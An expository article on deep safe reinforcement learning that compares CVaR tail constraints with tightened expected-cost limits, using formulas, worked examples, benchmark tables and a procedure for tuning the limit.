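# CVaR constraints versus tightened expected-cost limits in deep safe reinforcement learning

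## The two constraints and the question between them

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent must earn reward while keeping some measure of harm within bounds. The agent, usually a simulated robot in published experiments, follows a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights by trial and error. Besides the reward, the designer defines a safety cost, such as one point for every time step a robot spends inside a hazard zone, and sets a limit on it.

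Most methods limit the average cost of an episode (one complete run of the task). Others limit the average cost of only the worst episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Advocates of CVaR argue that an average limit allows policies that are harmless on most runs but disastrous on a few. A simpler remedy is to keep the average limit but set it lower.

### Cost returns, limits and tails

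The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed it as the main formalism for research on safe exploration in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. A CMDP has states, actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a nonnegative cost function, and a limit d. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, usually gives later steps less weight.

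The cost return C of an episode is the sum of its costs, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ and so on. C is random because the start, the environment and the policy's choices vary from run to run. An expected-cost limit requires the mean of C to be at most d. Papers differ on whether to include the discount factor γ, and some use both versions. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use discounted costs in training but evaluate the finished policies on undiscounted totals, with d = 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

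Value at risk (VaR) and CVaR, two measures borrowed from finance, describe the high-cost end of the distribution. Both need a tail fraction α, the share of worst episodes under consideration. VaR is the smallest cost level that at least a share 1 − α of episodes do not exceed, so VaR ≤ d exactly when at most a share α of episodes exceed d. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) bases its method on this equivalence. CVaR is the mean cost return over the worst α share of episodes. It is never lower than VaR or the overall mean, so a policy with CVaR ≤ d also has VaR and expected cost no greater than d.

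Ten episodes are enough to show the difference. Take α = 0.2, so that the tail is the worst two episodes, and compare an erratic policy with a steady one:

| Policy | Cost returns of ten episodes, sorted | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 60, 90 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Steady | 15, 15, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 25, 25 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

With d = 25, both policies meet the average limit. Both also meet the VaR limit, since no more than two episodes in ten exceed 25 and VaR doesn't measure how far they exceed it. Only the CVaR limit separates the two policies. The erratic policy fails it because its two bad episodes average 75.

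The symbol α has two conflicting meanings in this literature. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, use it for the tail fraction, as do Tetteh and Fleming, so 0.1 means the worst 10%. Jung and colleagues use it for the confidence level, so the same worst 10% is written as 0.9. Oh has used both conventions. The lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning* present TRC and later define CVaR with a factor 1/(1 − α), which makes α the confidence level. If someone enters 0.9, meaning the worst 10%, into a program that expects the tail fraction, the program averages the worst 90% of episodes. For the erratic policy, that gives 22, which is under the limit, instead of the correct 90. From here on, α always means the tail fraction.

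### How an average limit enters training

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method that does not account for safety costs. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and estimates an advantage A for each action taken, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. It then makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Because PPO passes over the same batch several times, these updates can move the policy far from the one that gathered the data. To limit this, PPO tracks the ratio r between an action's new and old probability and maximises the average of min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A). With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value does not increase this objective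 further. On seven simulated robot tasks, the normalised score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

The Lagrangian method enforces the cost limit d by adding a penalty to the objective. The policy maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), where J_R is the mean reward return, J_C is the mean cost return, and λ is a non-negative multiplier. After each batch, λ changes in proportion to J_C − d, rising if the policy is over the limit and falling if it is under. PPO needs only a small change, which is to replace the advantage A with the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. The method reacts late because λ grows only after the policy has violated the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the update rule to integral control in engineering, which brings oscillation and overshoot, and adds terms to damp them.

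A trust-region method directly limits the size of each policy update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard version, TRPO. TRPO estimates how a candidate policy would perform by reweighting the actions in data from the old policy. The estimate relies on the states the old policy visited, so it is accurate only for policies close to the old one. TRPO therefore maximises the estimate subject to a cap δ on how much the two policies differ on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The underlying theory suggests a penalty on divergence instead, but the theoretical coefficient would make the steps very small.

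Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, adds an expected-cost limit to this scheme. Each update goes roughly as follows:

1. From the current batch, CPO estimates the mean cost return and how it would change with the policy's weights.
2. It looks for the step that gains most reward while the predicted mean cost stays at or below d and the divergence stays within δ. Near the current policy it can treat reward and cost as linear and the divergence as quadratic, which makes the problem quick to solve.
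3. A line search shortens the step if the sampled estimates still break a condition.
4. If no step inside the trust region can meet the limit, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

CPO also has a multiplier, but recomputes it from scratch at every update instead of raising it gradually. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot trained with the gradual multiplier kept roughly to its cost limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then its cost rose sharply. CPO kept the cost close to the limit.

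*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the "worst-case constraint violation" at each update. Here "worst case" means the largest amount by which the *mean* cost return might exceed d after an update, not the cost of the worst episodes. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400 times the largest expected cost advantage in any state. CPO's good record of meeting limits on average cost rests much more on experiments than on this guarantee.

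### The case for limiting the tail

Kim and Oh argue for CVaR by comparing two policies whose cost returns follow normal distributions with the same mean but different spreads. The system fails when the cost return exceeds some level. The policy with the wider spread fails more often, yet either both policies satisfy an expected-cost limit or neither does. For example, if both means are 20, the standard deviations are 5 and 10, and the failure level is 40, the narrower policy fails about 3 times in 100,000 episodes and the wider one about 2,300 times.

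The training rule also doesn't account for the tail of the cost distribution. As Tetteh and Fleming point out, the Lagrangian update depends only on J_C − d, so two policies with the same mean cost produce the same change in λ even if their tails differ. They give the example of a policy with cost 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and cost 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

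An average limit allows the erratic policy but doesn't favour it, so the choice depends on the reward. The argument is therefore strong on tasks where taking risks raises the reward, say where passing close to hazards reaches the goal sooner, and much weaker where careful driving is also fast. Jung and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a car can take either of two roads to its goal and the road with the lower average cost has the longer tail. A car that chooses by average cost takes the road where a catastrophe is more likely.

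Measured policies do show the gap, but the evidence is mixed. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard expected-cost methods on PointGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot steers to a goal among hazards. CPO had a mean cost of 19, under the limit of 25, but a CVaR of 139 for the worst tenth of episodes, which is the failure that advocates of CVaR constraints warn about. However, the CPO agent had barely learned the task, with a return of 2.9, while three of the other methods had returns of about 25. All four other methods exceeded the average limit, with mean costs between 47 and 55, so their bad tails are little evidence of what happens when a policy meets that limit.

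### The rival: the same method with a lower limit

The limit on average cost does not have to stay at d. A designer who wants the worst episodes to stay around 25 can train against a tightened limit d′ of 10 or 5, then check the tail against 25. Since costs are never negative, lowering the mean far enough must also lower the tail.

People who work on these constraints already accept the principle of tightening an expected-cost constraint. Achiam and colleagues recommend building a factor of safety into CPO. They add a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, which leaves the limit d unchanged but makes it harder to meet. Their purpose was to absorb approximation error, not to control tail costs. Jung and colleagues, who argue for a different constraint, remark that a designer who wants no costly events at all should set the limit on average cost close to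 zero.

CVaR ≤ 25 is a stricter constraint than mean ≤ 25, so an agent that meets it is almost certain to have milder bad episodes than one trained to an average cost of 25. A fair test compares it with an agent trained by the same expected-cost method under a tighter limit.

Tetteh and Fleming tested tightened expected-cost limits on a small scale, using two locomotion tasks where the cost counts steps above a speed limit. They trained PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, the second of which reuses old experience, with expected-cost limits d′ of 25, 10 and 5. A method passed if its CVaR at α = 0.1 stayed within 25. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, both methods passed with d′ = 5. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC-Lagrangian passed with d′ = 10 and PPO-Lagrangian failed at all three limits. Each setting had a single training run, so the results show that tightening can work, but not how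 often.

Tightening the expected-cost limit can exclude policies whose worst episodes are acceptable. In the ten-episode example, the erratic and steady policies both average 20, so any limit low enough to exclude the erratic policy also excludes the steady one, whose worst episodes were acceptable. How much reward is lost depends on what other policies the task allows.

### Three questions for the evidence

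A lower CVaR counts in a method's favour only if the reward has not fallen, because an agent can avoid cost by giving up on the task. Tetteh and Fleming report a SAC-Lagrangian agent on PointPush1, a box-pushing task, with a mean cost of 8 and a return of about zero. Its worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost of 76.

A CVaR-trained agent may have learned to avoid rare disasters in particular, or it may incur less cost everywhere, which a tightened limit could also achieve. In *Saute RL* (2022), on a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, a CVaR-constrained agent had a mean cost of 1.02 during training, against 16.65 for TRPO with an ordinary Lagrangian, and slightly less reward (2.72 against 2.91). Its mean cost was 94% lower, but the cost level that one episode in a hundred exceeds was only 39% lower (39 against 64). The agent was far more careful overall, and without a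 run of the ordinary method at a tightened limit, we can't tell whether CVaR contributed anything beyond that caution.

*How much data and tuning does each constraint need?* With α = 0.1, CVaR depends on only the worst tenth of episodes, so a batch of 30 leaves three from which to estimate it. Kim and Oh address this by assuming that cost returns follow a normal distribution. Jung and colleagues criticise that assumption in an earlier CVaR method because real cost returns generally don't follow one. Tightening the expected-cost limit needs no tail estimate during training, but nobody knows the right d′ in advance, and each value tried requires another full training run.

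## When a tightened average limit can replace a tail limit

When costs are never negative, the mean and the CVaR bound each other, which narrows the search for a suitable d′. On some tasks, a tightened average limit and a CVaR limit allow exactly the same policies. On others, no value of d′ yields the policy that is best under the CVaR limit. The arguments below compare the best policies that each limit allows and don't address whether training finds them.

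### A limit low enough for any task

Split the episodes into the worst α share and the cheaper rest. The worst share contributes α × CVaR to the overall mean:

mean = (contribution of the cheaper episodes) + α × CVaR

The first term can't be negative, so α × CVaR is at most the mean. Since CVaR is also never below the mean,

mean ≤ CVaR ≤ mean/α.

The upper bound also follows from a standard formula, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) applies to non-negative losses. CVaR is the minimum of η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α over all thresholds η. At η = 0, this expression equals the mean divided by α, so CVaR can't be larger than that.

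An average limit of αd guarantees CVaR ≤ d for any cost distribution. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, that limit is 2.5. If each step in a hazard adds one point of cost, a robot may spend an average of 2.5 steps per episode there. The useful values of the tightened limit d′ therefore lie between 2.5 and the nominal 25. A smaller tail fraction widens this range, which runs from 0.25 to 25 at α = 0.01.

The guarantee is exact when every episode outside the worst fraction α has zero cost, and some trained agents come close to that. For the SAC-Lagrangian agents that Tetteh and Fleming trained on PointPush1, CVaR was 9.5 times the mean, so nearly all the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. On Hopper, the tightened limit is far stricter than necessary, because the same method had a mean cost of 70 and a CVaR of 97, a ratio of only 1.4. The limit also rules out the steady policy from the ten-episode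 example. That policy's CVaR of 25 is acceptable, but its mean of 20 exceeds the guaranteed limit of 5 at α = 0.2.

### Tasks where the two limits coincide

Suppose an episode has zero cost unless the robot crashes, and a crash always costs more than d. If at most a share α of episodes end in a crash, the worst α share includes every crash, and CVaR equals mean/α. If more episodes end in a crash, the worst α share consists only of crashes, so CVaR is above d and the mean is above αd. Either way, a policy meets the CVaR limit exactly when its mean is at most αd, so the guaranteed limit of 2.5 excludes no policy that the CVaR limit allows. For a crash that costs 100, both limits allow crashes in up to 2.5% of episodes.

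In this all-or-nothing case, the average is also more informative than the CVaR early in training. If the share of episodes that crash falls from 40% to 20%, the mean halves, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 does not change because the worst tenth of episodes are still all crashes. Tetteh and Fleming examined a SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah whose costs roughly fit this pattern, with separate low and high clusters and 85 of 200 episodes above 250.

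A second case is a cost return that follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ under every policy. Kim and Oh use the formula

CVaR = mean + kσ, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. At α = 0.1, k is 1.755. With σ fixed, CVaR ≤ d is the same condition as mean ≤ d − kσ. For σ = 10, the tightened limit is about 7.5, and for σ = 3 it is about 19.7.

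The σ = 10 figure needs caution because a normal distribution with mean 7.5 and standard deviation 10 would give about 23% of episodes a negative cost, which is impossible. The normal model is more plausible when the spread is small compared with the limit. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, k would have to be 3 instead of 1.755, by the inequality behind *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*.

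The exponential distribution, in which low costs are common and higher ones steadily rarer, avoids the problem of negative costs. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) derived its CVaR in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*. VaR is the mean times ln(1/α), and CVaR is VaR plus one more mean, because exponential costs above a given level exceed it by the mean on average. The tightened limit is therefore d/(1 + ln(1/α)). With d = 25 and α = 0.1, this is 25/3.30, or about 7.6.

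CVaR is a constant multiple of the mean whenever every policy's costs have the same shape and differ only in scale, as with the exponential. The formulas of Norton and colleagues give that multiple for the Weibull distribution, which can be more skewed than the exponential, and for the Pareto distribution, whose tail is heavier. The table shows the limits for d = 25 and α = 0.1.

| Distribution of cost returns | CVaR | Tightened limit d′ |
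|---|---|---|
| Zero, or more than d | 10 × mean, while at most 10% of episodes are costly | 2.5 |
| Weibull, shape 0.5 | 5.95 × mean | 4.2 |
| Normal, σ = 10 | mean + 17.55 | 7.5 |
| Exponential | 3.30 × mean | 7.6 |
| Pareto, shape 2 | 3.16 × mean | 7.9 |
| Normal, σ = 3 | mean + 5.27 | 19.7 |

The Pareto row doesn't have a tighter limit than the exponential row, despite the Pareto's heavier tail, because the worst tenth of episodes doesn't include enough of the far tail to show the difference. At α = 0.01 the Pareto does need a tighter limit, since its CVaR is 10 times its mean and the exponential's is only 5.6 times.

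A wrong assumption about the cost distribution can make d′ too loose or too strict. Suppose a designer assumes exponential costs and sets d′ = 7.6, but episodes actually cost 100 if the agent crashes and 0 otherwise. The agent may then crash in 7.6% of episodes, which gives a CVaR of 76, about three times the limit of 25. If costs are exponential but the designer sets d′ = 2.5, CVaR stays at or below about 8, although 25 was acceptable. It is safer to train with a trial value of d′ and measure the resulting CVaR than to rely on one of these formulas.

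### The condition behind these cases

In each case above, a policy's mean cost determines its CVaR. More generally, a tightened average limit can replace a CVaR limit when CVaR is the same increasing function of mean cost for every available policy, though the function can be flat in places, as in the crash example. The policies with CVaR ≤ d are then exactly those with mean cost at or below some threshold, so setting d′ to that threshold allows the same policies. The best policy is therefore also the same, whatever the reward.

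The condition fails if even one policy has a lower mean but a higher CVaR than another. For any d between their two CVaRs, the CVaR limit allows only the policy with the lower CVaR. No average limit can do the same, because any that allows this policy also allows the one with the lower mean. The two roads of Jung and colleagues are such a pair. The condition also fails for two policies with equal means and different spreads, as in the argument of Kim and Oh.

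Tetteh and Fleming's measurements include such reversals. OQ-SAC in the table is their method, which reuses old experience and penalises the predicted cost of the worst outcomes. PointGoal2 is a harder version of the PointGoal1 navigation task.

| Method | PointGoal2: mean | PointGoal2: CVaR | PointPush1: mean | PointPush1: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55 | 475 | 8 | 76 |
| OQ-SAC | 58 | 358 | 20 | 204 |
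| PPO-Lagrangian | 90 | 297 | 49 | 396 |

On PointGoal2, CVaR falls as the mean rises, but on PointPush1 the two rise together, and the ratio of CVaR to mean stays between 8 and about 10, much as in the crash example. These figures are averages over three training runs per method, and every CVaR is far above the limit of 25. The reversal on PointGoal2 is good evidence that no single function links mean and CVaR there, but it doesn't show how policies near the limit would compare.

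Requiring the condition to hold for "every available policy" is also stricter than it seems. In the exponential case, a mean cost of 7.6 gives a CVaR of 25. But if a policy stands still in half of all episodes and has exponentially distributed costs with a mean of 15.1 in the other half, its overall mean is again 7.6 while its CVaR is 39.5. An agent that can refuse to act in some episodes can therefore break the condition even if its costs are exponential whenever it does act. The condition still holds in the crash example when the agent can stand still, because every episode still costs either nothing or more than d.

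A designer might test the condition by training the average-cost method at several limits and plotting the CVaR of each result against its mean, but a smooth rising curve would not confirm that the mean controls the tail. The method looks for the policies with the most reward for their average cost, so the plot leaves out all the others. One of those may have a higher average cost but a much shorter tail, which is a good tradeoff under a CVaR limit but a bad one under an average limit.

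### Three policies that separate the limits

A small invented example shows how this happens. It is a worked illustration, not an experimental result. Take d = 25 and α = 0.1, with three policies available:

| Policy | Cost of an episode | Mean cost | CVaR | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 100 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Z | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

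Policy A is careful and incurs a small, steady cost. Policy B takes a shortcut that usually works, and policy Z doesn't attempt the task. B's CVaR is 50 because, in the worst tenth of its episodes, half cost 100 and half cost nothing. The agent may also pick one of the three policies at random, with fixed probabilities, before each episode. A neural-network policy could do something similar by committing to a route at its first step.

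Under the CVaR limit of 25, A alone is allowed, with a CVaR of 10, and it earns 8. If B replaces A in a share b of episodes, episodes that cost 100 make up 5% × b of the total. The rest of the worst tenth cost 10 each, so CVaR is 10 + 45b, which reaches 25 at b = 1/3. The best mix is two thirds A and one third B, which earns 8 + 2/3, or about 8.67. No mix that includes Z does better.

Under the average limit, the best policy is pure B whenever d′ is at least 5, because B has the highest reward and a mean cost of 5. Its CVaR is 50. When d′ is below 5, the agent has to mix B with something that has a lower mean cost. B earns 2 points of reward per unit of mean cost and A earns only 0.8, so the best choice is to mix B with Z, which does nothing. The CVaR of this mix is ten times its mean cost, so it falls to 25 only when d′ is 2.5. At that limit, the agent uses B half the time and Z the other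 half, for a reward of 5.

The CVaR limit thus allows 73% more reward for the same CVaR. Yet a plot of the tightened runs would show a perfectly proportional relationship, with CVaR exactly ten times the average cost at every d′ up to 5. A never appears on that plot because B earns more at a lower average cost. Without random draws, the gap is wider. The CVaR limit leads to A and a reward of 8, while the only tightened limits that meet the CVaR target lead to Z and a reward of 0.

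Choosing between A and B at random can raise CVaR above the weighted average of their separate CVaRs. In the best mix, that average is 23.3, but the actual CVaR is 25. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) gives the intuition that rolling a die to choose between two models adds variability of its own. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) proves that the CVaR of a mix (there called expected shortfall) is never below the weighted average of its parts. VaR can fall on either side of that average. If the aim were to minimise CVaR, a random draw could therefore never beat the better of its ingredients, and *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) mentions this property as a way to show that non-random policies suffice. Here the aim is to maximise reward, and CVaR is only a limit. A alone leaves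 part of that limit unused, so mixing in some of B increases the reward.

The size of the advantage depends on how well the careful policy does the task. If A earned 2.5 instead of 8, the best mix of A and B would earn 5, the same as under the tightened limit. If A earned less than 2.5, the CVaR limit would also lead to the half-B, half-Z mix.

For one particular reward, a tightened average limit can replace the CVaR limit even if the general condition doesn't hold, as long as the best policy under the CVaR limit earns at least as much as every policy with an equal or lower mean cost. Setting d′ to the mean cost of this best policy makes it optimal under the average limit too. The mix of A and B doesn't meet this requirement, because its mean cost is 8.33 and B earns more at a mean cost of 5.

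In theory, tightening the average limit can match the return achievable under the CVaR limit but never exceed it, provided both policies must keep CVaR within d. The CVaR limit already allows every policy that meets this condition. If tightened training does better in practice, the cause must lie in training: a noisy tail estimate, a wrong assumption about the cost distribution, or an optimiser that fails to find the better policy.

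### Signs to look for in a task

Tasks in which one accident ends the episode are the best candidates for a tightened average limit. If an accident has a cost greater than d and nothing else has a cost, an average limit of αd is exactly equivalent to a CVaR limit of d. Both constraints then limit the probability of an accident, and estimating CVaR only adds noise.

An average limit also works well when violations are many, small and independent. Suppose a robot has the same small chance of breaking a speed limit at each of 1,000 steps, regardless of what happened before. The spread of the violation count then depends almost entirely on its mean, so lowering the mean also lowers the tail. An average limit of about 17 keeps CVaR within 25, which is much looser than the 2.5 needed for a guarantee. Real violations tend to come in runs, however, because a robot that is too fast at one step is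 usually too fast at the next, and these runs lengthen the tail.

A tightened average limit is less likely to be an adequate replacement for a tail limit when one mistake can lead to a long string of costs. Tetteh and Fleming plotted how costs built up within episodes, and in the worst navigation episodes violations accumulated over large parts of the run. On such a task, agents that enter hazards equally often could differ greatly in how quickly they get out. An agent that gets out faster but enters more often could have a higher mean cost and a lower CVaR.

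The clearest sign that a tightened average limit may fail is a choice between kinds of risk, such as a slow road with frequent scrapes and a fast road with rare collisions. If the fast road has both the higher reward and the lower average cost, the task has the structure of the A, B and Z example, and tightening the average limit pushes the agent towards inaction rather than the slow road. This conflict disappears if the slow road has the lower average cost.

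If the task description doesn't show whether a tightened average limit is enough, a designer can compare the mean cost and CVaR of varied policies, including a deliberately slow one and some from other training methods. If one policy near the limit has a clearly lower mean but a clearly higher CVaR than another, that is a reason to try a CVaR constraint. Small differences are weak evidence, because even 100 evaluation episodes leave only ten in the worst 10%.

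## Training with a tightened expected-cost limit

PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO all take the expected-cost limit d as a setting, so tightening it only requires replacing d with a lower value, d′. The effort goes into finding a d′ that brings the measured CVaR just under its target.

### The search for d′

In PPO-Lagrangian, d′ enters only the multiplier update, λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d′)), where η is a step size. TRPO-Lagrangian has the same multiplier update but takes trust-region steps. In CPO, d′ replaces d as the cap on the predicted mean cost. The search itself is the same for all three:

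1. Choose the tail fraction and the target CVaR, here α = 0.1 and d = 25.
2. Train a pilot policy with d′ = d and measure its mean cost and CVaR on fresh episodes.
3. Set the first tightened limit. If the gap between CVaR and mean is small compared with d, subtract the gap from d. If it is large, multiply d by mean/CVaR instead.
4. Train at this d′ and measure the CVaR on fresh episodes again.
5. If the CVaR is above 25, lower d′. If it is far below 25, raise d′. Repeat until the CVaR is close enough.

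The expected-cost limit can be tightened by subtracting a margin, which suits costs whose spread stays fixed, or by multiplying it by a factor, which suits costs whose distribution keeps the same shape as its scale changes. Neither assumption has to hold exactly, because the next measurement corrects the guess.

*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar loop to train a controller for a simulated bioreactor that must respect two bounds with 99% probability. The loop tightens the bounds themselves, not an expected-cost limit, and targets a violation probability instead of a CVaR. It first trains the controller without margins, simulates 1,000 batches, and sets each initial margin to the gap between a high quantile and the mean. An optimiser then rescales the margins, with retraining each time,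 for at most 13 rounds. Adding the margins reduced the share of constraints the controller broke from almost half to zero, and lowered the final product concentration only from 0.167 to 0.163.

A margin based on a worst-case inequality needs further tuning. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) starts from Cantelli's inequality, notes that it leads to overly conservative policies, and multiplies the margin by a tuned factor between 0 and 1.

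For step 5, a designer can use bisection, which tries the midpoint between a d′ that failed and a lower one that passed, or a grid of preset values such as 25, 12, 6 and 3. Bisection is reliable only if lowering d′ always lowers the CVaR, which doesn't always happen with trained policies. When *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) swept the cost limit for CPO on a medical task, one variant was almost perfectly safe at some limits and clearly less safe at others. A grid would reveal such a pattern, but bisection could discard the range that contains the best limit.

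### An example with three limits

As a hypothetical example, suppose the pilot policy has a mean cost of 24, a standard deviation of 24 and a CVaR of 80. Subtracting the gap of 56 between CVaR and mean cost from the limit of 25 gives a negative limit, which no policy can meet. The normal formula also gives a negative limit, because its margin is 1.755 × 24 ≈ 42. Multiplying the limit by the ratio of mean cost to CVaR gives 25 × 24/80 = 7.5, which is used as the first tightened limit.

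| d′ | Mean cost | CVaR | CVaR ÷ mean | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 80 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 7.5 | 7.4 | 34 | 4.6 | 14 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 23 | 4.9 | 11 |

At d′ = 7.5 the CVaR is still too high because the tail shrank less than the mean. A mean of 2.5 would guarantee a CVaR of at most 25, so the search continues between 2.5 and 7.5. The midpoint, d′ = 5, meets the CVaR limit. Linear interpolation between the last two rows gives a CVaR of 25 at d′ ≈ 5.5, with a reward of about 11.5. Another round of training would therefore gain roughly half a point of reward, which is worthwhile only if repeated runs at the same limit differ by less than that.

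### Counting the runs

Results vary with the random seed, so each d′ needs several training runs. With five seeds, the example takes 15 runs, including five for the pilot, and the four-value grid takes 20. Without a pilot, bisection from the full range of 2.5 to 25 needs five values, or 25 runs, to narrow d′ to an interval 0.7 wide.

The time needed for extra training runs depends on the simulator and the method. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) trained each policy for 20 million steps, so ten extra runs of that length would add 200 million. It also reports that, on one navigation task, policy updates took about 12 times as long per round of data with PPO-Lagrangian as with TRPO-Lagrangian, because PPO-Lagrangian makes up to 40 passes over each batch. But *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark built on the video game Doom, reports that a run of 500 million steps takes about two hours.

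Much of this work is reusable. Any study of the task needs the pilot as its ordinary baseline. If the designer records the cost of every evaluation episode, the same runs can also be used for other tail fractions and targets. Training can start from the policy learned at the previous limit, as Petsagkourakis and colleagues did, so that their later rounds needed less training than the first. A Lagrangian run should then carry over λ as well. If λ were reset to near zero, the policy would drift towards higher cost until λ rose again. Warm starts complicate comparisons, because the final policy has learned from more data than one trained from scratch.

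### How low limits fail

**The multiplier can grow so large that the agent stops earning reward.** Costs can't be negative, so λ can fall by at most ηd′ per update. Suppose d′ = 2.5 and the untrained policy has a mean cost of 50. Each update then raises λ by 47.5η. If the agent later stands still and incurs no cost, λ falls by only 2.5η per update, so undoing one early update takes 19 updates, compared with one under the untightened limit d = 25. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps, which reduces this imbalance. The symptoms of this failure are a cost far below d′ and a reward near zero while λ stays high.

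The usual remedy is to cap λ. *RECREG* (2026) caps it at 100. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers on each task and sets the cap at the largest one before the return falls to 75% of its value with no penalty. The resulting caps were 30 on one goal-reaching task and 10 on another. Those agents adjust λ after training, so these values may not carry over to PPO-Lagrangian, but the method for choosing them could. However, if λ is at the cap and the cost is still above d′, lowering d′ further has no effect.

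The multiplier can also rise too slowly. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 0.5 failed to converge even on two simple tasks, probably for this reason. CPO reached the best policy on both tasks and stayed roughly within the limit, but it learned slowly.

**CPO makes only recovery steps.** These updates reduce cost and ignore reward, and a phase of them is normal early in training. If the trust region never contains a policy that meets d′, the phase never ends and the agent never learns the task. The logged mean cost is then above d′ at nearly every update, and the reward is flat or falling.

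Wagner and colleagues illustrate the lasting damage with a small example. An agent can enter a state where one action is safe and earns reward and another incurs a cost. If the limit is zero and the starting policy sometimes takes the costly action, CPO never raises the probability of entering that state above its starting value, even though the best policy always enters it. The agent can reduce cost by avoiding the state as well as by learning to take the safe action there. A small positive limit removes this particular problem, because CPO can pursue reward again once the mean cost is below d′.

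How small d′ can be depends on the task. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning needs a mean cost of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on one pushing task, and well below 1 on speed-limit and circling tasks. If they are right, the guaranteed limit of 2.5 is too low for much of the navigation benchmark, at least with these methods.

**The cost swings around d′.** With the Lagrangian method, these swings can last throughout training. The measured CVaR then depends on where in the cycle training stops, so a given d′ can meet or miss the CVaR limit by luck. Swings that are harmless around a limit of 25 are also large relative to a limit of 5. HASARD reports such fluctuations for PPO-Lagrangian and finds that the PID version by Stooke and colleagues consistently meets its limits. Measuring CVaR at several late checkpoints instead of only the last one exposes the problem.

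**The mean cost falls but the tail stays bad.** In this case, training lowers the mean as intended, but by making costly episodes rarer rather than milder. Wagner and colleagues' figures for Point Goal, a hard navigation task, show this pattern. With a limit of zero, CPO had a mean cost of 9.3, and 14% of its episodes had any cost. Those episodes therefore averaged about 66, which puts the CVaR at α = 0.1 between 66 and 93. PPO-Lagrangian had a mean of 42, with 53% costly episodes averaging about 79. CPO's mean was 78% lower, but the average cost of its costly episodes was only about 16% lower. When searching for a tightened limit, the warning sign is a ratio of CVaR to mean cost that climbs towards 1/α, which is 10 here. At that ratio, no limit looser than d′ = αd will keep the CVaR within d.

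### The extreme case: a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit makes no sense when any cost means a catastrophe. They therefore set the limit to zero for ten existing methods on Safety Gymnasium and compared these methods with their own trust-region method, SB-TRPO, which requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction.

RCPO is an early Lagrangian method, and P3O raises its multiplier steadily to a fixed maximum. PCPO and C-TRPO are related to CPO. FOCOPS and CUP compute an update, then project it back onto a permitted set of policies. In the table, "Safe" means the share of episodes with no cost. All figures are averages over five seeds.

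| Method | Car Circle: reward | Safe | Point Goal: reward | Safe | Swimmer: reward | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 86% | 2.8 | 47% | 40 | 57% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 81% | 0.1 | 79% | 21 | 33% |
| PID Lagrangian | 1.3 | 91% | −2.3 | 81% | 0.7 | 95% |
| RCPO | 11 | 90% | 0.0 | 85% | 19 | 67% |
| P3O | 7.6 | 94% | 0.05 | 64% | 110 | 88% |
| CPO | 1.0 | 99% | −1.5 | 86% | −3.8 | 99% |
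| PCPO | 12 | 89% | −1.6 | 81% | −8.2 | 13% |
| C-TRPO | 0.6 | 97% | −2.5 | 88% | −18 | 97% |
| FOCOPS | 8.4 | 96% | 6.5 | 34% | 20 | 88% |
| CUP | 9.6 | 75% | 7.2 | 15% | 38 | 90% |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 2.4 | 68% | 49 | 98% |

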